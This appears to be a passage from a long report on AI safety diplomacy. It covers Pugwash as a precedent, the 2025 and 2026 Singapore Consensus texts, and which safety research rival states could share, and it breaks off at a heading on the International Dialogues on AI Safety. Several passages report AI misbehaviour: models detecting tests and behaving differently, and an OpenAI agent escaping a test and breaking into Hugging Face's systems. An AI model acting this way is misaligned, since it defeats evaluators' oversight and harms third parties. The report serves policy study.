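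The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash with a significant part in preparing the treaty. Bernd Kubbig, who published a study of the subject in 1996, called the scientists "icebreakers", according to Kraft and Sachse. The sequence of events fits their view, because Soviet scientists heard the argument and rejected it, then discussed it for several years before their government accepted it.

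Interest in limiting missile defences could also have arisen without Pugwash. In March 1963 Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in The Washington Post that American military experts believed the attacker would always have the advantage over any foreseeable defence. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote secretly to the Soviet leadership in July 1967, urging it to accept the American offer to limit defences. He was not a Pugwash participant, so his letter shows that Soviet weapons scientists knew the argument but not that they learned it from the conferences. Two months later the United States announced a missile defence of its own, which gave Moscow a practical reason to want a limit.

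Pugwash probably made it easier for the Soviet leaders to change their minds by making the argument familiar to people they trusted. But the leaders probably would not have signed if they had still been far behind in offensive missiles or confident that their own defences would work.

### Controlled scientists with good connections

Evangelista's wider theory, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), concerns the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised dictatorship few people can influence policy, but a scientist who is one of them can take an idea directly to the leadership. Soviet members of the Continuing Committee such as Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were free to criticise their governments, but their governments had little interest in listening.

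Other historians put more weight on state control. Fabian Lüscher studied the Soviet group, Doubravka Olšáková the Czechoslovak one and Gordon Barrett the Chinese one, and all three found that the state supervised its scientists closely. China sent a participant in 1957, but its later involvement depended on its relations with Moscow, and it stayed away for more than two decades after the two countries fell out. Soviet scientists in official talks were no freer. In May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed, the Soviet government abruptly withdrew from a joint programme of seismic research while its scientists were still in Geneva discussing it. Jacobson and Stein write that this embarrassed the scientists considerably.

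These findings are compatible with Evangelista's theory. A government that chooses its scientists and questions them afterwards will at least hear what they learned. But it can also use them to deliver a message. A Western participant could not easily tell whether a Soviet colleague had changed his mind or received new instructions. Some critics even described Western campaigners for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

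Western governments were suspicious of the conferences at first but later began to use them, a change Kraft and Sachse date to around the Moscow conference of 1960. American participants came to include Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger. Britain's included Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft, both senior government advisers, and Zuckerman wrote a report on Pugwash for the Ministry of Defence in September 1961. These ties gave Western participants the access to government that Rotblat lacked, but they also made the two sides more alike, since some Westerners now reported to officials as the Soviet participants did.

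Quarrels between governments also affected the conferences. Rotblat recalled that new Soviet nuclear tests "cast a deep shadow over the gathering" at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961. The American war in Vietnam caused bitter arguments later in the decade, but it also led to one of the clearest examples of Pugwash serving as a channel between governments. In 1967 Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist on the committee, went to Hanoi with Raymond Aubrac, an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh. They delivered an American proposal for peace talks and reported back through Kissinger. The attempt failed within months because neither government was ready to accept the other's terms.

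Pugwash's influence is hard to measure, partly because of its own rules. The committee preferred to settle sensitive matters by telephone or in person, its minutes were brief, and many of the relevant government papers remain classified. If an official heard an idea from someone who had heard it at a conference, there may be no record. Kraft and Sachse therefore suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long the organisation has lasted. Its admirers can also cite praise from Mikhail Gorbachev and the Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash and Rotblat shared in 1995. These signs show that politicians valued the meetings, perhaps for what they revealed about the other side, but do not show that the meetings changed any decisions.

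The evidence of influence is much stronger for the seismic stations than for the treaty on missile defences, although the stations proposal led to nothing. The treaty mattered far more, but scientists were only one of several causes. People who copy Pugwash can probably expect to put ideas in front of leaders sooner, but should not count on getting those leaders to agree.

### Could AI scientists do the same?

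Some AI scientists, including participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, cite Pugwash as a model. Pugwash's two proposals got as far as they did under conditions that only partly hold for AI.

Pugwash scientists had access to leaders who could act on their proposals. Khrushchev could order a seismic station built on Soviet soil, and Kennedy could accept or refuse the offer. In AI, many of the scientists who best understand the strongest models work for private companies. A president can regulate those companies but may know little about what they are building. A company's chief executive knows more but cannot bind competitors. A Pugwash for AI would need participants with access to both presidents and chief executives.

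Company employees would find it difficult to represent only themselves. They have signed confidentiality agreements, they often own shares in their employer, and a company lawyer might tell them beforehand what they can say. The Soviet academicians were in a similar position, and their case suggests that such people are still worth inviting, provided everyone knows whom they report to. An independent professor could speak more freely, but might have no more influence on the companies than Rotblat had on the British government.

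Pugwash's proposals also dealt with definite objects. A negotiator can count seismic stations, and a satellite can photograph the large radars that a missile defence needs. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly count data centres or advanced chips. A limit on what a model can do would be much harder to write, because developers can improve a model after training and can copy it without building anything a satellite would see.

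Parity may be the hardest condition to meet. In his 1962 letter, Feld warned that a minimum deterrent would appeal to Moscow only if the United States, which then had many more missiles, gave up that advantage. The treaty on missile defences came only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Even parity does not guarantee restraint. In 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd complained that Soviet tests had ended American nuclear supremacy, and he opposed a test ban because new weapons might restore it. An American politician who sees their country's lead in AI narrowing could reason the same way, while Chinese officials may refuse any limit that would keep their country in second place. If rivals will accept limits only when they are about equal, the timing of an agreement depends on the course of the race, which scientists can do little to change.

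The earliest work at Pugwash may also be difficult to repeat with AI. Fallout crossed borders, and Japanese scientists could analyse the ash from the fishing boat without American permission, so independent researchers could dispute what officials said about the danger. Independent researchers studying an unreleased AI model have to rely on what the company that built it chooses to tell them.

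## The Singapore Consensus and its limit to research priorities

On 26 April 2025 the government of Singapore brought employees of leading American AI companies together with scientists from China and elsewhere to agree on what researchers should study to make AI safer. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the result in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition that July.

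Both groups excluded AI policy research, which makes the Consensus a good test of a technical agenda. But the second group came much closer to governance than one would expect from this exclusion, and its members ended by warning that research would not be enough.

### Who took part

Eight scientists planned the first meeting. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and one in Singapore. By 2026 the planning committee had 14 members, five of them from Chinese institutions. It also included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

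Officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, helped write both editions. None of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked for a Chinese organisation, but one of the three lead writers in 2026 came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all had employees among the contributors in both 2025 and 2026. The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mainly from universities and research institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2026, people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined them. A Huawei employee therefore contributed to the same text as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the United States has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019. No one from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers,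 is listed as a contributor in either year.

Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union sent people from their AI safety institutes or AI offices both times. In 2026 two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from a US federal agency.

The arrival of the Chinese companies fits the argument that a research agenda makes it easier for rivals to attend, but does not prove it. The organisers may have invited more companies the second time, and Chinese companies had more reason to care about safety as their models improved.

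### What "consensus" meant

The planners started mainly from the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, assessed the evidence on AI risks. They also used published research agendas from companies and government institutes. They sent a draft to all the participants, collected comments in writing and in person, and revised the text several times. Neither group describes taking a vote, so the drafters seem to have judged for themselves where people agreed.

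As at Pugwash, participants gave their views "in their individual capacities" (Bengio et al.), so an engineer could endorse a line of research without committing an employer to pay for it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the contributors also did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. In 2025, Song and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI within several years, with some thinking it implausible and others thinking it likely.

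Scientists who disagree about this can still support the same list. One who thinks loss of control is implausible may still want better tests for it, perhaps to show that the others are wrong. But a government that can fund only three projects needs to know which three matter most, and with an unranked list of dozens of topics, it has to decide that itself.

### The research they want

The 2025 edition has three main parts: risk assessment, development and control. Each is meant as a layer of protection that may catch what another misses. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth.

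Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. One priority is to design tests that AI models cannot recognise as tests, because some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

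The part on development covers how to build safer systems. Before training a language model, developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from the text it will learn from. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model trained on filtered text was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to teach it about biological hazards than models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

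Control means watching a system while it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong. For example, a company might have a second program check a chatbot's answers before users see them. Researchers want monitoring that is cheap enough to run constantly and hard to evade. They also want to know how far people can trust one AI system to supervise another, because companies increasingly rely on this for their safety work.

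Societal resilience means limiting the damage when the other measures fail. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered it in one paragraph at the end of the part on control. The 2026 group gave it a chapter because cases of misuse had multiplied. One priority is to screen synthetic DNA orders worldwide, so that someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still cannot buy the material to act on it.

Both editions use "verification" in the engineering sense of checking that an AI system meets its specification. Separate passages on computer hardware discuss checking whether a country keeps its promises.

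### What Boeing and Airbus share

Both groups base their case for working with a rival on what they call *areas of mutual interest*, meaning safety work that rivals can share without giving up much competitive advantage. They took the idea from a 2025 study by Ben Bucknall and others, which examined what safety research geopolitical rivals could share. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards.

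Some safety knowledge gives its owner hardly any advantage over competitors, so a company loses little by sharing it. Sharing it is also in the company's own interest if it might prevent a competitor's accident, because an accident can frighten the public away from every company's products. Examples of such knowledge in the two editions include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and filters that remove dangerous material from training data. Song and colleagues made an exception for techniques that draw *more* dangerous abilities out of a model, which could be sensitive to share.

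The second edition made a slightly weaker claim. Areas of mutual interest were described in 2025 as things developers had their own interest in sharing widely, and in 2026 as things on which they could collaborate with "minimal downside risks". A company may see little risk in collaborating and still have too little reason to do it.

The 2026 edition also gives a reason to doubt that sharing safety methods has little commercial cost. Bengio and colleagues write that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They call progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". If so, a company that learns to make agents reliable will sell more of them and has a good commercial reason to keep the method to itself. It has less reason to withhold a filter that blocks weapons recipes,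 because customers aren't paying for one.

Aviation is an imperfect comparison in other ways too. Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, and their governments do not fear that safer airliners will help an enemy. Both companies also answer to regulators who can ground an aircraft, and they share safety information under binding rules. An AI company that refuses to share faces no comparable international system.

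### How the boundary moved

Comparing the two editions shows how far the second group went towards governance while keeping the same formal limit.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy research | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Order of the priorities | By type of research | By type of research, then again under seven policy areas |
| Red lines | A call for technical "red lines" or risk thresholds | A further call for clear, usable red lines on loss of control |
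| Hardware | Could help to check compliance with international agreements | Could let companies and states prove that they keep commitments |
| AI agents | A research topic | A research topic, plus a companion report on managing their risks |
| Technical solutions | "Necessary" but "not sufficient" | "Far from sufficient", with a call for robust policies |

Red lines and international agreements had already come up in 2025, but only briefly. The 2026 group gave them more space and addressed governments more directly.

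The seven policy areas range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety and loss of control. The Consensus says that it is "not a policy document" and that it arranges the topics this way to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. But some of the topics are hard to keep technical. Under biological and chemical security, for example, it asks for "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". Deciding what risk is acceptable takes more than measurement, as it did with the five-kiloton threshold at Geneva in 1958.

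The red lines in the Consensus also differ from a ban between states because they are measurable warning points, such as a model's ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack. A red line of this kind is usable if a tester can tell whether a model has crossed it. The Consensus leaves open who would then have to stop, and what would happen to a company that carried on.

The passages on hardware changed more surprisingly. In 2025 Song and colleagues described tools built into chips that would let the companies renting out computing power see what their customers were running, and might also block unauthorised computations. The passage in the 2026 edition emphasises privacy and no longer mentions blocking. A chip could issue a trustworthy statement about who had run what, where and how much, but the hardware's owner would learn what a customer was running only if the customer chose to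 share that statement.

No reason is given for the change, but it probably makes the idea easier for a rival to accept. A Chinese company that uses American chips would have good reason to fear a device that could report on its work or shut it down. It might accept one that helped it prove a claim it wanted to make. But a developer with something to hide could decline to share the statement, unless an agreement required it to.

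The companion report on AI agents goes furthest towards telling companies what to do, setting out ten principles. One is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. An agent that books flights, for example, should not be able to read its user's medical records. Another is *interruptibility*, which means that people can always pause or stop the agent, and that it cannot disable the switch they use to do so. For each principle, the report describes what developers already do and what official bodies in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union require or recommend. This comparison is meant to show where national rules are similar enough for countries to recognise each other's standards.

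This is governance by most definitions, although it is voluntary and the paper describes its findings as exploratory. The participants probably found it acceptable because the paper collected guidance that governments and companies had already issued, so nobody had to agree to a new rule.

The main report's conclusion is openly political in places. Bengio and colleagues write that treating AI as a race between global powers is not in the interest of any nation's people. They urge the leaders of those powers to agree to share information and collaborate on research. They also ask policymakers to make developers report more about their systems, because researchers need the evidence.

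The limit therefore let participants discuss how to set a threshold or how a state might prove that it had kept a promise, but not say what the threshold should be or what anyone should promise. The main text of the 2026 edition proposes no ceiling on the power of AI models and does not discuss military uses of AI. American and Chinese participants would have had the most trouble speaking only for themselves on those subjects.

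### Effects so far

In the main text of the second edition, Bengio and colleagues do not credit the first edition's list of research priorities with leading a funder to pay for work on it, American and Chinese laboratories to run a test together, or a government to cite it in a standard or law. They still describe research funding and collaboration between competitors as hopes. They also report that investment in making AI more powerful continues to outpace safety efforts, although this would be true even if the first edition had persuaded some funders.

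The clearest result of the first meeting is that it led to a second, with a larger Chinese role. The companion report drew on draft standards for AI agents from official bodies in China and the United States, which suggests that governments have influenced the Consensus. It is harder to establish that the Consensus has influenced governments.

Singapore's ministers have made proposals that closely resemble the list. On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on relations with China that countries could regulate AI differently and still find common ground. He wanted them to agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards, and how to report incidents (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

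A month later, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely before considering anything larger. Wong wanted to include near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting requirements. He also pointed out that information about the safety of the most advanced models comes from the companies that develop them. He modelled the proposal on aviation, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

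Both editions of the Consensus recommend shared incident reporting and compare it with the way aircraft manufacturers share data about accidents. Singaporean officials helped write both, so the Consensus probably had some influence on Wong's proposal. But his more urgent reasons came in July, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted beyond their instructions. One OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

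The same caution applies to the American and Chinese plans of autumn 2026 for an incident channel and an exchange of testing practices. Both are consistent with the Consensus, but officials could easily have thought of them without reading it.

### The hosts' case

Neither edition gives a reason for excluding policy research, but the organisers' statements suggest the familiar one that facts should be settled before rules. In the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they describe the first edition as a foundation for conversations among policymakers, scientists, industry and the public. They also call it a "living document" that remains open to comment.

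The hosts also present safety as good for business. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that people "will not use a technology they do not trust", as quoted in GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. Song and colleagues wrote that a trusted AI industry would have "maximal space for innovation". A government that dislikes regulation can support research on these grounds, which matters when the American president opposes global rules that could constrain AI.

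Singapore stands to gain commercially from hosting, much as Jordan gained a laboratory by hosting SESAME. Tan compared the country's ambitions in AI with its success as a financial centre, where companies and investors from different parts of the world can operate with confidence. Singapore wants business from both American and Chinese companies, so it has good reason to avoid hosting a meeting that either government might resent.

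Singapore has also raised the subject of rules. On 26 September 2026, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations General Assembly that countries should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions. He also suggested that AI might need an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development.

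Singapore has thus taken research to one forum and rules to another. An American who rejects the convention can still attend the scientific meeting, because attending does not imply support for the convention. But the separation also means that the people who know what testers can measure may be absent when diplomats decide what to require.

### A list that binds nobody

The Consensus is open to the usual objection to technical agendas, that shared research obliges nobody to act. A developer can even help write the ten principles on AI agents and then release an agent that violates several of them.

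Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Bengio and colleagues themselves. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not make companies act. Their clearest example is sexual imagery. They cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. They consider the science in this area fairly mature and say it still needs common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. More research might help with such safeguards, but it will not make companies install filters that already exist.

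The objection is weaker for dangers that nobody yet knows how to manage. Testers cannot reliably assess a model that can detect when it is being tested, and developers cannot yet protect an open-weight model against a determined user who retrains it. Without better methods for both, a government that wanted to ban the release of dangerous models would have to rely on the developers' word. For these problems, a list of research priorities is a reasonable place to start if someone funds the research.

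Scientists at a technical meeting could judge, for every danger on their list, whether a method is missing or companies are failing to use one, as the 2026 group did for child safety. They are well placed to do this. Their judgement would bind nobody, but it would make it harder for a government or a company to call for more research when the problem is that existing methods aren't being used.

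## Which AI safety research rivals can share

The Singapore meetings relied on the assumption that rivals can discuss much safety research without helping each other compete. In the month of the first meeting, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined how far that is true in their paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), asking how working with a rival in each of four research areas might damage a country's security. They found less risk in verification and shared safety procedures, which hosts tend to treat as governance, than in testing models for dangerous abilities, which sounds purely scientific.

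### Working in parallel and working together

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into two kinds. In *coordination*, the parties state a shared view or agree on a goal that each pursues separately. In *collaboration*, they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024, because the statement set up no joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated later that year when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together.

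Joint work gives spies and saboteurs more opportunities than separate work does. If American and Chinese laboratories test each other's models, both have to give a rival's engineers access. They can avoid this by each running an agreed test on their own models and publishing the scores. A host that is nervous about a topic can therefore keep it on the agenda but propose a way of working on it that requires less contact.

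American and Chinese scientists already do more joint AI research than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. These figures come from ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, a database maintained at Georgetown University. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

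Published papers also reveal little about what companies keep secret. Relations between the United States and China have cooled as well. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, under which the US government investigated Chinese researchers in the United States to prevent foreign interference and theft of intellectual property. It also found that Britain and Germany integrate their AI research with American research but not with Chinese research. A British or German host would therefore probably know its American guests much better than its Chinese ones.

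Officials have met far less often than scientists. The two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### A lock the United States gave away

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had good locks, and the United States did not need a treaty or anything in return. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

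Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a method that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the same reason for sharing: "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control" of an AI far more capable than people. It concludes that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans, such as a worldwide moratorium or an international agency, fail.

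The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, while a method that makes an AI model safer can also make it more capable. Researchers call this side effect a *capability externality*.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. To improve it, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Then they adjust the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

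Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. It works as a safety method because a model learns to refuse to help with a crime if people prefer answers that refuse. But people also prefer clear and useful answers, so the same training turns a clumsy text generator into something customers will pay for. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. If an American company had taught the method to a Chinese competitor to improve safety, it would also have shared much of what makes a chatbot worth buying.

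A government may hope that its rival never loses control of an AI system and still be glad if fear of losing control slows the rival down. A technique that removed that fear would help the rival catch up, which weakens the argument that shared interest is a reason to share it.

### Four risks in four areas

Capability externalities can cause two of the study's four risks. Shared research may advance the most powerful models everywhere, which is a problem for a government that wanted to keep the new abilities to itself. It may also help a rival more than one's own side, which mainly worries the country in the lead. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows how both can happen. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company.

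The other two risks would exist even if nobody's models improved. Joint work can expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, to estimate whether a model could attack a country's power grid, researchers may need to know a lot about the grid. Joint work also gives a dishonest partner chances to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

Universities and governments already ask scientists to screen foreign research partners by checking sanctions lists, looking for military links and consulting the US list of goods under export control. Bucknall and colleagues thought that few of these checks dealt with the specific features of a given technology, so they assessed four areas of AI safety in which cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. Three of these are *protocols*, which are written procedures such as a common format for reporting AI incidents; *infrastructure*,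 which means shared tools such as testing software or a computing centre; and *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances the most capable models generally | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
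| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues add that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. The ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements. All the researchers worked at Western institutions, so a Chinese team might have seen other dangers, for instance in verification tools that depend on American chips.

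The table also has no row for training methods, although the study's example of a capability externality comes from that area. Such a row would probably have looked worse than the others. By design, the study leaves the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols have the lowest risk partly because they record what everyone already knows, so rivals may also learn the least from working on them together.

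### Confirming a claim and discovering a fact

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" for checks on systems as well as on states' promises. Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the person checking needs to learn only whether a claim is true. If a company declares that it trained a model on a certain collection of text, an inspector who has both the text and the model can try to confirm the claim. Finding out what an unknown model was trained on is a different task, which could reveal trade secrets. A method of proving how much computing power a training run used also probably does nothing to improve the model.

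The parties can also limit in advance what an inspector sees. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply one of its own.

Working together on verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may notice how its owner guards it, and engineers who help to design a checking device could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. They also think joint design would help, since each side is more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped to build.

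*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. This would prepare the way for verification and help each government judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophic. But it would reveal much more than research on verification methods would. Each country could use the data centre locations to choose targets, and a country that admits to being behind may encourage its rival to press on.

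Protocols avoid most of these problems because rivals can write them without access to each other's systems. Two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without describing any of their own. They could even work on standards for protecting *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it, while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

The study's rating for openings for harm may be too generous here. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states and companies use international standards to promote their own interests, though they consider such misuse by China the exception. A standard can also contain a deliberate weakness. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had put a back door into a method for generating random numbers that had become an international standard. That history gives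 Chinese delegates reason to inspect American proposals carefully.

### Why weapons tests are harder to share

Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival improve its models, even though an evaluation only measures a model. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to find ways to get the best performance out of it, and anyone can use those techniques. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers still use the instruction, and developers have built it into some products. If it had been secret, an American who explained it to Chinese colleagues as a testing method would also have shown them how to improve their models.

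Sharing tests for weapons-related abilities can also help a rival build weapons or dangerous models. An examiner who asks a model how to make a nerve agent has to know whether the answer would work, so a good test includes an expert's account of how to make it. Even without the answers, a government that wants a dangerous model can use the scoring system to measure its progress towards building one.

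Whether rivals can safely test AI models together depends on the subject and form of the test. They can safely compare how often their models make false or biased statements. Experts from several countries are also better at testing models in many languages than experts from one country. Writing test questions together carries little risk, but letting a rival test an unreleased model carries more. Early experiments suggest that one party can run a test without seeing all of another's private data.

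In the American plan to exchange "best practices" with China on evaluating advanced models, the term could cover protocols, such as when a company should test, who should do it and how to record the results. It could also cover the questions in a bioweapons test or the techniques for getting answers, which are riskier to share.

### The safest subjects concern rules

The two areas that Bucknall and colleagues judge most suitable for sharing, protocols and verification methods, are close to governance. Protocols tell companies what they should do or achieve. Many verification methods would have little purpose without a commitment to check. The study cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, whose measurements served an arms control treaty.

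A host that drops verification and standards from the programme to make the meeting less sensitive may make it more sensitive, because the scientists would have more time for training methods and tests of dangerous abilities, which are more useful to a rival. Bengio and colleagues cite the study in support of sharing verification methods, standards and certain risk evaluations, as the Singapore Conference on AI did a year earlier. However, the study ranks evaluations among the harder areas to share.

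Governments may not welcome even the safer subjects. Besides the security risk of what a rival could learn from a conversation, politicians consider what the conversation might lead to. A government that wants no limits on AI has reason to avoid even harmless research on verification, because once a method worked, it could no longer use the excuse that limits are unenforceable. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that protocols could become more political than their other three areas, and that politics could make the science less rigorous.

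Some people see the closeness to governance as a reason to start there. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the switch from "safety" to "security" in the names of official institutes reflects a change of purpose. In its view, "safety" implies that countries are vulnerable to a common danger, while "security" implies an advantage for one country to maximise.

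### When mathematics became a state secret

An official who opposes sharing can object that nobody knows in advance which research will prove sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that precautions may become inadequate once a technology's dangers are clearer.

Events in cryptography in late 2026 considerably strengthened the objection. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, according to a joint statement from Anthropic (2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies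 had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

In early December newspapers reported that the NSA, which breaks codes for the American government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, added that Google had paused too and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and insisting on seeing significant code-breaking results first. The government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers at the companies and forbid them to read it.

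The findings came from the kind of testing that safety researchers recommend, and they were themselves dangerous. This supports the study's view that evaluations are hard to share, and suggests that "moderate" understates the risk in some cases. The restrictions could also affect verification. Some proposed methods of auditing a model without seeing inside it rely on cryptographic proofs, and a broad rule on cryptography might make it hard for Americans to discuss them with foreigners. However, the NSA's reported concern is with breaking codes.

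Critics doubt that secrecy will work. Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research anyway, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, while the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. Secrecy may therefore give defenders some, but probably not all, of the time they need.

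Publishing everything at once would be worse, at least while most systems use the weak encryption. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied a project that gave a small group of large American firms access to a powerful model for finding software flaws, while the provider's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms. These terms worked like an export control, although a private company had set them. Within six months, the American firms had more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms. But attackers also learn from every disclosure that helps defenders.

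The US government found a compromise on 2 December, when it warned that some encryption was weaker than people had believed and told them to replace it. A Chinese bank could act on the warning as easily as an American one, without anyone having to explain how to exploit the weakness. The gift of the nuclear locks was similar, in that it gave a rival useful protection without sharing knowledge of the weapon.

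A neutral host could ask scientists to make the same division, describing a danger and a remedy but leaving out the method. It would still have to expect some topics to be withdrawn from the programme at short notice, and a withdrawal can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

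## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the red lines they propose

The Singapore meetings kept policy off the agenda, but some of the same scientists had already begun discussing it at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met in this series since October 2023 to agree on what governments should require and forbid. Four computer scientists founded it: Yoshua Bengio, who headed the second Singapore report; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The dialogues follow the model of Pugwash, and each meeting likewise ends with a public statement.

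### From registration to red lines

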